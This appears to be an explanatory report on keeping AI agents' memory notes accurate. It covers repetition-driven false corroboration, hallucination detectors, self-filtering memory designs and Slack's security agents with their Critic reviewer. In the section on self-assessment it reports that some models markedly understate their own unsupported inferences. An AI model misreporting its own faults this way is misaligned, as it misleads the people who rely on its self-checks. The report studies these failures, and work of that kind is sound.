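Repetition can outweigh a better source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. Most models favoured the agency's table, but all 13 favoured the user's when it appeared twice, although the repetition added no new source. Attributing the two copies to different users had about the same effect. Naming both users above a single table had much less effect, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text.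 Instructing the models to disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. They might have done better if they had been allowed to reason before answering.

### Keeping the origin of each note

To prevent false corroboration, each note and later summary can include a pointer to the part of the source record it came from. Software can then count the distinct sources behind a claim. The three covenant notes would count as one source because they all come from the same email.

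Separate documents can share an origin too. Minutes of a board meeting may only repeat what the finance director wrote in an email. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet, usually through a news agency, a shared owner or syndication.

One remedy tested was to show the model only one report from each group of copies. To recognise rewritten copies, software checked how many of an article's names, figures and quotations were new. When ten rewritten articles repeated a false claim, the remedy cut phi4's acceptance of the claim from 67% to 14%, and its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. Llama's acceptance of the false claim fell from 62% to 9%, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. The software was much worse at recognising articles that journalists had adapted from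 a common source, catching only 17%. The remedy did not help when two sources had agreed on the same lie.

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, applied the idea to agents' notes. In a synthetic test, 59.7% of stored entries were wrong when the system relied on how often agents repeated them. When it grouped notes that shared a source, prompt or tool, the share fell to 4.0%, and the system sent 15.1% of candidates to a person. On 120 candidates from the researchers' own projects, errors fell from 44.2% to 3.2%, but people had to review 69.2% of the candidates. A simpler rule, which sent people every candidate that lacked independent support, had a similar error rate of 3.3% and required review of 49.2%.

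All this depends on accurate pointers to sources, which models often leave out. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 400 stored entries against the conversations they came from, without counting earlier entries as independent evidence. When an entry's own citations failed to support it, a wider search of the conversation found support in nearly 60% of cases. Software could instead log every document in the model's context window when the model writes a note, but the log would include many documents the model did not use for that note.

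### Repetition worth keeping

An executive summary deliberately repeats statements from the body of a report. Software should check that the two agree, so that an editor who corrects a statement in the body also corrects it in the summary.

Independent corroboration is also worth keeping. If a bank letter and a separate calculation by the auditor both showed that Harrow Mills had breached its covenant, the second document would add evidence but no new fact, so the report could state the breach once and cite both. Guan's system does this by keeping a pointer to every passage that supports a merged claim. For facts that appeared in at least two documents, it found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 31% when it did not merge claims across documents.

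Embedding similarity is a poor way to tell independent reports from rewritten copies. Metales and colleagues found that independent accounts of an event scored almost as similar to the original article as rewritten copies did.

Identical wording can also describe separate events. In one set of AI-written answers about patients' risks, 51.3% of the text was passages the model had generated repeatedly, according to *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026). Removing duplicates from such a set also discards genuine repeats, such as the same finding in two patients. Likewise, if Harrow Mills had settled claims from two suppliers on 12 March, two notes reading "supplier's claim settled, 12 March" could both be needed. Adding each supplier's name would stop the software merging them.

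## How well a model can judge its own statements

A filter that screens stored notes often has no documents to compare them with. Suppose the email about Harrow Mills's covenant has left the context window and only the note "Covenant breached in Q3" remains. The filter can still use the probability the model gave each word, the agreement among repeated answers, the model's internal activity, and the model's reply when asked whether the note is right. Each signal catches some errors, but none reliably catches an error the model makes confidently every time.

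### The probability of each word

At each step a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and software can often read these probabilities. If a model writes "2025 revenue was £38.6m" after giving "38" a probability of 55% and "36" 40%, the near tie is a reason to check the figure. Software usually averages the uncertainty over a statement, because multiplying the probabilities would give longer statements lower scores. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of 35%.

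The probabilities a model assigns to its words measure how expected each word is, and an expected word can be false. If its context contains the mistaken note "Covenant breached in Q3", the model will write "breached" with near certainty. A correct sentence can also get a low probability because there were many ways to word it.

Researchers usually grade uncertainty scores by AUROC, which here is the chance that a false statement scores higher than a true one. Suppose two false statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC measures only the ranking, so someone still has to choose the score above which the filter drops a note.

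Pawar and colleagues tested a score called TopK, which adds the average uncertainty per token to the variation in the model's confidence across ten answers. On 200 questions about finance and law, it had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.72 for GPT-5.4. On questions about short Wikipedia passages, it had an AUROC of 0.45 for GPT-4.1-mini, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Agreement among repeated answers

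Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* measures this by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. Software sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, describe the usual rule for grouping, which is that two answers belong together if each entails the other.

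Suppose a model answers five times when asked how much Harrow Mills paid its supplier:

- "£350,000"
- "It paid £350,000"
- "The sum was £350,000"
- "£200,000"
- "The file does not say"

The groups hold 60%, 20% and 20% of the answers, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. With five answers, entropy ranges from 0, when all agree, to about 1.61, when all differ. A value of 0.95 is a reasonable sign that the model is guessing, but it does not identify the right answer. Only the fifth answer is faithful to the file, and a majority vote would have chosen the invented £350,000.

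If the model instead reads the note "Covenant breached in Q3" and is asked five times whether the company breached its covenant, it will probably say yes each time, giving an entropy of 0, the same as for a well-supported fact. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, all ten answers fell into a single group in 39% of hallucinated cases on ambiguous general-knowledge questions and in 99% of those on financial summaries.

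### Two signals on financial summaries

To make the financial summaries difficult, Pawar and colleagues had a language model write 200 fictional texts of about 500 words each, many of them full of similar company names and nearby figures. The tested models summarised the texts, and GPT-4.1 labelled the summaries by comparing them with the texts, which the detection methods could not do. Labelling succeeded for 171 texts.

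The table gives the AUROC of five of the 13 methods. "Graded similarity" measures how alike the repeated summaries are without sorting them into groups. CoCoA multiplies the improbability of a summary by its average difference from the repeated summaries. Stacked is a classifier trained on labelled examples to combine word-level and meaning-level signals.

| Method | GPT-4.1-mini, first run | GPT-4.1-mini, new run | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 |
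|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Graded similarity | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| CoCoA | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Stacked | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Most of these scores are close to 0.5, the score for guessing. When the researchers generated new summaries with the same model, TopK fell from 0.61 to 0.31, which means that hallucinated summaries in the new set usually looked more certain than faithful ones. Because the signal can reverse between runs, nobody could safely use it to set a threshold for a filter.

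Semantic entropy may have failed partly because of how the researchers grouped answers. They put two summaries in the same group if the similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.90, and two paragraphs that differ only in one revenue figure could easily meet that threshold. Graded similarity can reflect smaller differences, which might be why it reached 0.72 for GPT-5.4, but it did no better than guessing for the other models.

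Combining signals worked better in other tests. Stacked, which takes this approach, had the best or tied-best score in 11 of 26 model-dataset pairings and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. It needs labelled examples from the kind of work it will check. On every dataset, the leading method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method.

Li and colleagues combine scores in a way that also limits false alarms. They first collect questions that the model answers reliably. For each score, they calculate

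p = (1 + number of reliable questions scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of reliable questions)

If 4 of 999 reliable questions score at least as high as the new one, the new question's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. With four scores and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the method flags the question if the smallest p-value is below about 0.012, the second smallest below 0.024, the third below 0.036 or the largest below 0.048. The limit holds only if new questions resemble the reliable ones, so an auditor would need a new set of reliable questions for a new type of file. The tests covered short answers from models that are now old.

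### Classifiers that read internal activations

While a model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from these numbers whether a statement is false. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a simple probe can flag errors as the model writes with almost no extra computation.

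In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on long answers dense with names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each item as supported or not. The best probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which also involved light retraining of the model, had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the probe caught 72% of the hallucinated items and semantic entropy caught 39%.

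That is a large improvement, but most of the probe's flags would still be false alarms. If a report contained 200 such items and 8 were false, the probe would flag about 6 false items and 19 correct ones. The labels also contain mistakes. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

The probes are meant to detect invented items and are weaker on false relations between real ones. Obeso and colleagues also did not design them to detect contradictions with a source document. The probes might flag an invented case in a legal brief but miss a false statement such as "Harrow Mills breached its covenant", which contains no invented name or date.

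Results are much worse on text written from sources. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods, most of which use the model's activations. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from source passages, every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than guessing. On another collection, HaluBench, two probes trained on labelled examples reached 0.91, while methods without labels stayed near 0.5.

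The same paper explains why many earlier results looked better. In four of the six test collections, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. Simply comparing the two answers' wording, with no access to the model, gave a score of 0.98 on one of these collections. A probe that does well on such a test may have learned only how the wrong answers are worded.

But the RAGTruth result may overstate the problem. The researchers used only 500 examples, a fifth of them for testing, whereas Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000. Many of the methods produced one score for a whole answer, which could hide a single wrong detail. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) instead looked for the exact token where a hallucination begins. On RAGTruth answers by Mistral 7B, their best classifier found 21% of these starting points and was right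 about 41% of the tokens it flagged. This is far better than chance, since fewer than one token in 200 was a starting point, but too weak for a filter to rely on. The test set also had only 57 starting points.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that simpler measures based on the model's output probabilities detected hallucinations better than probes in every model above 410 million parameters. The advantage of probes was that they could give a warning before the model wrote anything. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associated with true statements corrected no errors in any of seven models. So even a good probe may only help a filter identify what to drop or recheck.

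### Errors that survive every rephrasing

Kim and colleagues separated two kinds of confident error in their tests of 14 methods. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 different wordings, with several instructions and settings. They called the original error a *semantic illusion* if any version produced the right answer, and a *confabulation* if the model was confidently wrong in every version.

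Confabulations initially made up 36% of the errors. The share fell to 4% after the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to answer "I don't know", because the model then expressed uncertainty at least once on most of these questions. Letting a model answer "not sure" may therefore give a filter more information than making the model choose between keeping and deleting a note.

The remaining confabulations were the hardest errors to detect. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of them, although results varied widely between detectors. They missed 36% of semantic illusions and 31% of the answers in which the model had expressed uncertainty, and a reader would already have had reason to check those answers.

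Activation-based signals detected confabulations more often than the other uncertainty signals, which makes sense because nothing in the wording of a confabulation expresses doubt. The questions were closed-book trivia, so a confabulation usually meant that the model lacked the fact. Misreading a note is a different kind of error, but repeated questioning would be just as unlikely to expose it.

### Asking the model outright

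The simplest method is to ask a model which of its statements lack support. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested this with statements about imaginary users. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 users, for example that someone is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat. The models then did six tasks, such as describing the user's home or choosing a birthday present.

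Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four groups: those that restated the facts, those that followed from them by one reasonable step, those that rested on a stereotype, and those that had no basis. Claims in the last two groups counted as *over-inference*. On a sample of 400 claims, a person agreed with Claude Opus 4.7 95% of the time about whether a claim was over-inference.

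Every model over-inferred, at rates from 35% to 49%. The rate was lower for birthday presents (27%), which a model could base on a stated hobby, than for descriptions of the person's home (58%), which it had no information about.

Each model then classified the claims in its own responses. Sun and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each model, which ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus. Eight of the 12 models scored at least 0.75. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks whole responses, although the paper describes it as a model ranking its own claims. An AUROC of 0.83 means that, given one response with an above-median rate of over-inference and one without, the model reported a higher rate for the first 83% of the time. This is useful for deciding which responses to review first, but it doesn't establish that the model could identify the unsupported sentence in a response.

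The self-reported rates were misleading when the researchers compared different models:

| Model | Over-inference it reported | Over-inference found by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Models that reported less over-inference tended to commit more of it. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would be a perfect reversal, but with only 12 models the plausible range ran from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no true reversal. Even so, the gaps between reported and actual over-inference in individual models are large enough to show that reporting few faults is not a good reason to choose a model.

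The likely cause is that some models label their own inferences more strictly than others. A filter that deletes whatever the model flags would remove only about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's unsupported claims, even if every flag were right. Kimi-K2.5 flagged so many claims that the filter would wrongly delete at least 15% of all its claims. Both estimates are rough because the model and the judge split the responses into claims separately.

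All the models had the three facts in their context during this review. Checking a note after its source has left the context window is harder, so these scores probably overstate how well a filter would perform in that situation.

### Inferences that pile up

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot on stored memory. Each model updated a profile of a user after every message over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles contained an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. The average for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 15.5 to 104.5, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at around 15.

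The models that added the most entries removed very few. GPT-5.5 dropped 0.4% of its entries per round, and the other four fastest-growing profiles lost between 1.4% and 5%. GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-8B replaced 70% to 82% of their entries each round, which would make them poor at preserving correct entries. The researchers saw no model withdraw an inference because a later message contradicted it. In round 2, GPT-5.5 stored that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle", and it kept the entry after the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun.

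For nine of the 12 models, the number of inferences grew almost linearly, as expected if each new message prompted a similar number of guesses. If old guesses had increasingly produced new ones, growth would have sped up.

The pilot used only two imaginary users, and the prompt allowed the models to remove an entry only if a new message directly contradicted it. That rule encouraged growth, so the totals are weak evidence about other memory systems. The models' failure to remove contradicted entries is more striking, though, because the prompt explicitly allowed those removals.

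### What a detector can learn from correct statements

Accurate text is easier to find than labelled mistakes, but Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that training a detector on accurate text alone cannot work in general. In their setting, a detector sees true statements one at a time and must eventually settle on whether a language model ever produces a false one. It can do this only if it could also work out the complete set of true statements, which mathematicians have long known to be impossible for most collections of possible sets.

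For example, suppose every statement has the form "invoice *n* exists", and the model's output includes every such statement. In reality, there may be a last invoice, or the numbers may go on forever. The detector receives the true statements for invoices 1 to 500, repeated over and over. If 500 is the last invoice, the model is wrong about 501, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. But then invoice 501 may turn up, followed after a long wait by invoice 502. If this continues forever, every invoice number exists and the model was right, but the detector keeps reporting hallucinations and never settles on the correct verdict.

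Labelled errors remove the problem because the detector can classify the model as reliable until the labelled examples include a false statement that the model would produce. Any such statement will eventually appear, and if there is none, the detector never has to change that classification. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection with labelled errors is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list.

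The proofs depend on several simplifying assumptions:

- Every statement is clearly true or false, and the examples contain no mistakes.
- An adversary may choose the order of the examples, although the researchers expect the same results with random ones.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- The detector has unlimited computing power and only has to be right eventually, with no deadline.

The negative result therefore does not rule out a detector that is right 95% of the time, or one that works on a narrow type of report. It also concerns detectors that have to infer what is true from examples, which is a different task from checking whether an email supports a note about a covenant.

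The positive result is also limited because it assumes that the labelled examples eventually include every possible statement, so the detector will at some point be shown the relevant error. In practice, experts label a few thousand statements and the detector has to generalise to new ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it will, although the trained probes did better than the unlabelled methods on HaluBench, which is consistent with the general lesson that labelled examples help.

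### When the writer and the checker are the same model

A separate review doesn't help much if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the writer. Two copies of one model have the same parameters, so they have the same gaps in knowledge. If the model treats "possible breach" and "breach" as interchangeable when writing a note, it may do so again when checking one. Training can make this worse. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models became more likely to choose falsehoods from their own rewarded reasoning, and a copy of such a model would share that tendency.

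A good checker can lose much of its benefit if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. The checker in the earlier example caught 80% of a report's eight false claims and left 1.6. If it shared the writer's mistake on four of the eight and caught 80% of the others, it would leave 4.8. A test with planted errors would not reveal this, because the writer did not make those errors.

Direct evidence that models judge their own work leniently is less clear. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), models audited solutions to difficult science problems for invalid shortcuts. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models' solutions. The researchers call this mild leniency, but GPT-5.2's solutions may have contained fewer shortcuts. Two other auditors flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so GPT-5.2 was stricter with its own work than they were. The researchers still excluded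 self-audits from their main results.

Further evidence suggests that models have trouble finding errors without help. Karbasi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models were much worse than people at identifying hallucinations and usually needed reliable outside feedback to improve. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck a running total, it hardly helped the thinking models.

One response is to use a stronger or different checker. Slack has a separate critic review the findings of its investigation agents. Obeso and colleagues tested probes from five models on one another's text and found that probes from larger models detected hallucinations better, whichever model wrote the text. Every probe also did better on text from smaller models, so text from the most capable models may be the hardest to check. A probe's scores on another model's text were usually within 0.02 to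 0.04 of its scores on its own model's text, so changing the model alone made little difference. Gupta and Buscaldi found that even a smaller outside model could match or beat the model that wrote the text at locating the start of a hallucination.

A model can accept a convincing falsehood even when it is judging another model's work. In one case from *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. The auditor, which never reviewed its own solutions, accepted the claim. A human expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

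Having the same model check a note in a new session might also help, because it no longer reads the earlier mistakes that could lead it to make more. The experiments on self-conditioning make this plausible, but they measured new errors in arithmetic rather than how well a model judges old notes. The model also has the same parameters in the new session, and if it receives only the sentence "Covenant breached in Q3", it cannot recover the missing word "might".

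Narrower questions seem to help more. Sun and colleagues also asked their 12 models to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts and to explain each inference. The judge rated only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences incorrect, compared with over-inference rates of 35% to 49% when the models wrote gift lists, letters and descriptions. The two measures may not be fully comparable, since an unsupported guess can happen to be correct. But the gap suggests that models can often separate evidence from guesswork when that is their only task. A filter could prompt the model with "Which words in the source state that a breach occurred?" instead of "Is this note accurate?"

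A model can usefully check its own statements only if it can read the source. In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while methods that used the model alone corrected almost none. The researchers suspect that even the 20% rate was low because the added material often lacked the missing fact.

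## How a self-filtering memory works

In a self-filtering memory, a language model decides which entries to write, keep, show or delete before later steps rely on them. The model can make a *false drop*, removing a correct entry that a later step needs, or a *false keep*, keeping an entry that is wrong or out of date.

Some memory systems delete entries without judging them. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, distinguishes systems that follow fixed rules from those that leave the decisions to a prompted model or to one trained for the task. GitHub (2026) says that entries in the memory of its coding assistant, Copilot, expire after 28 days. Such a rule is predictable, but it removes true entries along with false ones.

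Other filters select entries that are relevant, novel or recent, which does little to keep out errors. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, give the example of a text that says Alice graduated in 2012. A note that she graduated in 2015 is as relevant, novel and recent as the correct one, so the filter has to compare both notes with the text to find the error.

### Where the filter acts

Zhang and Li's filter acts before the model stores a note, while the source is still available. The model reads the note and its source and rates how well the source supports the note, from 0 to 1. It does this five times, and the software stores the note if the average is at least 0.7. For example, if the model checks the note "Covenant breached in Q3" against the Harrow Mills email and gives scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.68 and the filter rejects the note.

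For systems where nobody can tune the threshold, Zhang and Li propose one that rises as the memory fills. If the threshold rises from 0.5 when the memory is empty to 0.9 when it is full, a note that scores 0.6 gets in when the memory is 20% full but not when it is half full. How full the memory is doesn't affect whether the note is true. Zhang and Li recommend the fixed threshold where possible.

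A filter can also act when a model merges entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature in which Claude reads a memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store. Claude merges duplicates and replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value. This can resolve conflicts that a note-by-note filter would miss, but the latest value is not always the best. For instance, a figure in a manager's email sent after an audit would replace the audited figure. Claude also adds "new insights", which need checking because they are new claims. The original store stays unchanged, so a developer can discard the new one.

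Copilot checks memories when an agent is about to use them. Each memory cites the lines of code that support it, and GitHub (2026) instructs the agent to open those lines first. If the lines contradict the memory or do not exist, GitHub encourages the agent to store a corrected version. GitHub planted false memories and reports that agents caught them in every test, but it does not say how many tests it ran. In a separate trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. This trial did not measure the effect of checking the memories.

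Checking a note when it is used suits code because the agent can always open the current version. In an audit, a note can still match its source after a newer document has replaced that source, so the check also has to look for later documents, such as a bank letter confirming that Harrow Mills had met its covenant. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies this problem with agents that can make only a limited number of checks.

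### Who judges

In *ConsistencyGate*, the same model writes and judges the notes, so averaging five scores cannot correct a misreading that the model repeats every time. Alternatives include a stronger judge and a vote among several models, like the one Grolleau and colleagues used for hospital summaries.

Fixed rules avoid a model's misreadings, but they still miss some errors. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) requires every word of a new value to appear in the cited passage in the same order. This rejects an added "not", a substituted figure or a changed word order, but allows words to be left out. If the email reads "The covenant might be breached in the third quarter", then "covenant breached in the third quarter" passes. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not establish that a value is true.

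*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) combines four rules. A candidate fact must share enough wording with its source, match the source's dates, amounts and other exact values, name a subject that appears there, and preserve negation and uncertainty. The fourth rule should catch the missing "might". In an audit of 143 samples, the rules rejected 11 of 132 candidate facts, mostly because those facts overlapped too little with the source or contained an invented value. About two-thirds of the candidates contained no exact value, so the software could check them only with the looser rules. Rules about wording can also fail to recognise a good paraphrase, as word-overlap checks for duplicates can.

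### What the judge reads

A judge that reads only the new note can assess little more than whether it sounds plausible. If the judge also reads the stored entries, it can detect contradictions between them and the note. In two of Zhang and Li's tests, the judge compared new notes with a memory that the researchers had first stocked with correct facts. In ordinary use, the memory could already contain an early mistake, and the judge would then be more likely to accept notes consistent with that mistake.

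Reading the cited evidence avoids that problem if the citations are good. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record agents' work, rates an agent's own citations as the weakest kind of link. Links recorded by the surrounding software are more reliable, but they show only that the agent opened a document, so somebody still has to judge whether the document supports the note. A wider search can keep a valid note with incomplete citations from being rejected, but in tests by Liu and Zhao it also led two of three models to accept more unsupported notes.

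### What happens to a doubtful note

Deleting a note is the riskiest choice, because later steps cannot recover it. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) instructs a model that produces training examples to delete an entry only if it is clearly incorrect, obsolete, duplicated or unsupported. Labelling an entry is less drastic than deleting it, but also less effective. In Kwon's experiments, labelling entries as unverified roughly halved the wrong decisions.

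The software can also set a doubtful entry aside until there is more evidence. In *MemGuard* (2026), each entry has a quality score, a confidence value and a status of provisional, active, summarised or archived. By default, the model receives only active and summarised entries.

Keeping the raw source beside the note makes any of these decisions easier to correct. Eywa stores the original text before a model extracts anything from it, and never rewrites that text. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) store raw evidence, search cues and claims as separate types, and let the model treat only supported claims as facts.

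### One round, step by step

These parts fit together in a short loop:

```
draft notes from the current batch of documents
for each note:
    sources = passages the note cites + results of a search
    verdict = judge(note, sources)
    if verdict is not "supported":
        note = rewrite the note using only those sources
        verdict = judge(note, sources)

    if verdict is not "supported":
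        decision = set the note aside
    else if a stored entry already entails the note:
        decision = add the new sources to that entry
    else if the note contradicts a stored entry:
        decision = keep both, with dates, and flag the conflict
    else:
        decision = store the note with its sources

    log the first draft, sources, verdicts and decision
```

Suppose the batch contains the covenant email and the model drafts "Covenant breached in Q3". The judge finds no support for a breach, so the model rewrites the note as "Email: covenant might be breached in Q3", which passes. Deleting the first version instead of rewriting it would have removed the only warning about the covenant.

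The model also drafts the note "The auditor qualified the accounts". The software finds no source for it through the citation or the search, and rewriting does not help, so the software sets the note aside. If the next batch contains another copy of the email, a note drawn from that copy adds nothing new. The software attaches the second copy to the existing entry and should mark it as the same email.

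The log matters most when the judge is wrong. *MemTxn* records the evidence and result of each test, and keeps old versions of entries so that the software can restore them after a fault. An auditor would also need the log to count the notes that the filter wrongly dropped, and could do so by sampling the notes it set aside.

### Where the loop breaks

The loop checks only the notes that the model drafts. If the model leaves out the supplier's settlement, the filter cannot restore it. In Chen and colleagues' tests of memory systems, most failures began with missed facts. The note "2025 revenue £38.6m" would probably also pass the filter, even though it omits "unaudited".

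Stricter checking can reject valid entries, because small doubts about each detail can add up. Liu and Zhao took valid entries and asked models to confirm four extra details, all of them true. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed.

A model can also change an entry that has already passed when it next merges or rewrites it, so the software needs to check the entry again. The loop protects later steps only if they have no other source of unchecked notes, and a working system at Slack, the messaging company, has such a source.

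### Slack's security investigations

Slack uses AI agents to investigate security alerts. Its engineer Dominic Marks described the system in two articles, *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* (December 2025) and *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (April 2026). An investigation can take hundreds of requests to a model and produce megabytes of text.

An agent called the Director plans the work and puts questions to four Experts. They cover access, cloud infrastructure, source code and known threats. Each Expert searches its own data and reports findings, citing the searches behind them. A Critic, running on a stronger model than the Experts, then reviews the findings. No agent receives the message history of earlier runs. Three documents carry the memory instead:

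- **The journal** holds the Director's decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses. Every agent receives it.
- **The review** holds the Critic's comments and a credibility score for each finding.
- **The timeline** is the Critic's account of what happened and when.

The Critic starts from a summary of the findings but can open the evidence behind any of them. It can see the exact search an Expert ran, the data that came back and the tools the Expert had available. It can therefore notice that an Expert misread a result, and also that it searched in the wrong place. The Critic then scores each finding on a five-level scale. Slack has published the distribution for 170,000 findings:

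| Score | Label | Criterion | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources, nothing contradictory | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One corroborating source | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | Mixed evidence | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | Poor evidence | 10.4% |
| 0.0–0.29 | Misguided | No evidence, or misinterpreted evidence | 15.4% |

To build the timeline, the Critic combines its latest review, the previous timeline and the journal. It is instructed to include only events with credible citations, remove duplicate reports of the same event, and prefer the better-supported time when two conflict. It also lists up to three important gaps for the Director to pursue. During this step it works only from the text in its prompt and does not reopen the evidence.

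The Critic reviews the Experts' findings, but the journaling tool adds whatever the Director writes to the journal without checking it. A mistaken entry can therefore reach every agent's prompt, and the Critic may draw on it for the timeline.

A published example illustrates the risk, although its conclusion was correct. A developer installing a software package had triggered an alert about a kernel module, which is code that runs in the core of an operating system. At 09:35:15 the Director wrote in its journal that the alert was probably a false positive, and at 09:40:47 it recorded that all four Experts agreed. Any Expert that started work between those times would have had the Director's view in its prompt. According to the timeline, a "secondary analyst" had also used a wrong field name and searched the wrong path, so at least one part of the investigation was weaker than the unanimous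 verdict suggests. Slack itself warns that sharing too much information among agents encourages confirmation bias.

### What 170,000 scores show

The Critic rated 25.8% of findings, nearly 44,000, speculative or misguided. This is not a hallucination rate, because "misguided" covers both misread and missing evidence, so a true finding without a citation can get the same label as an invented one. A speculative finding may also turn out to be right.

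The figures also depend on the Critic's accuracy, which Slack does not report. Let π be the share of findings that deserve a low score, r the Critic's recall in marking them low, and f its false-alarm rate. Then

0.258 = rπ + f(1 − π), so π = (0.258 − f) / (r − f)

Three invented levels of accuracy would all produce Slack's 25.8%:

| r | f | Findings that deserve a low score | Low scores that are mistaken | Unsound findings among those that pass |
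|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 28% | 14% | 7% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 3% |
| 60% | 5% | 38% | 12% | 20% |

In the second case most of the low scores are wrong, and in the third a fifth of the findings that pass are unsound. Slack could narrow the range by having analysts score a few hundred findings without seeing the Critic's ratings. To learn whether the Critic improves investigations, Slack would also need to run the same alerts without the Critic, but it reports neither test.

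The best evidence that the Critic adds something is a single case. An Expert had judged that a monitoring process handled credentials securely. While reviewing the Expert's work, the Critic noticed a credential exposed in the text of a command. The Director shifted the investigation to the exposure, and Slack referred it to the team responsible. One success doesn't establish how often the Critic misses such problems, but it shows the value of letting a reviewer open the evidence.

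Slack worries that the Critic could give a "false sense of assurance", since it is also a language model. Slack addresses this in three ways. The Critic uses a stronger model, which should make fewer errors and understand the evidence better. Its instructions limit it to judging the findings it is given, because models are more likely to hallucinate when asked broad, open-ended questions. The timeline must also form a coherent account, which Slack expects to remove hallucinations that the Critic misses.

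The first two replies are reasonable grounds for expecting fewer errors, but neither gives an error rate. In the credential case, the Critic noticed something an Expert had left out, and limiting it to submitted findings could also make it less likely to notice such omissions. The reply about coherence makes the strongest claim.

### Coherence as a filter

According to Slack, a hallucination can survive in the timeline only if it fits the evidence better than any competing real observation. But an invented event may have no competitor. In Slack's example, the timeline shows the developer's session as active from 09:29:01 but lists the login itself as missing from the evidence. If an Expert invented a login at 09:28:40 from the developer's usual address, it would contradict nothing and would fill a gap. It might even raise the timeline's score, because timelines without significant gaps score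 higher under the scoring guide.

Slack says the process removes findings that contradict the broader narrative, so it might remove a true one. If an intruder had stolen the developer's password, a login from an unfamiliar address would be the most important finding, but the process might drop it because it contradicted the harmless explanation suggested by the other findings. This is a serious weakness in security work because intruders often try to make their activity look routine.

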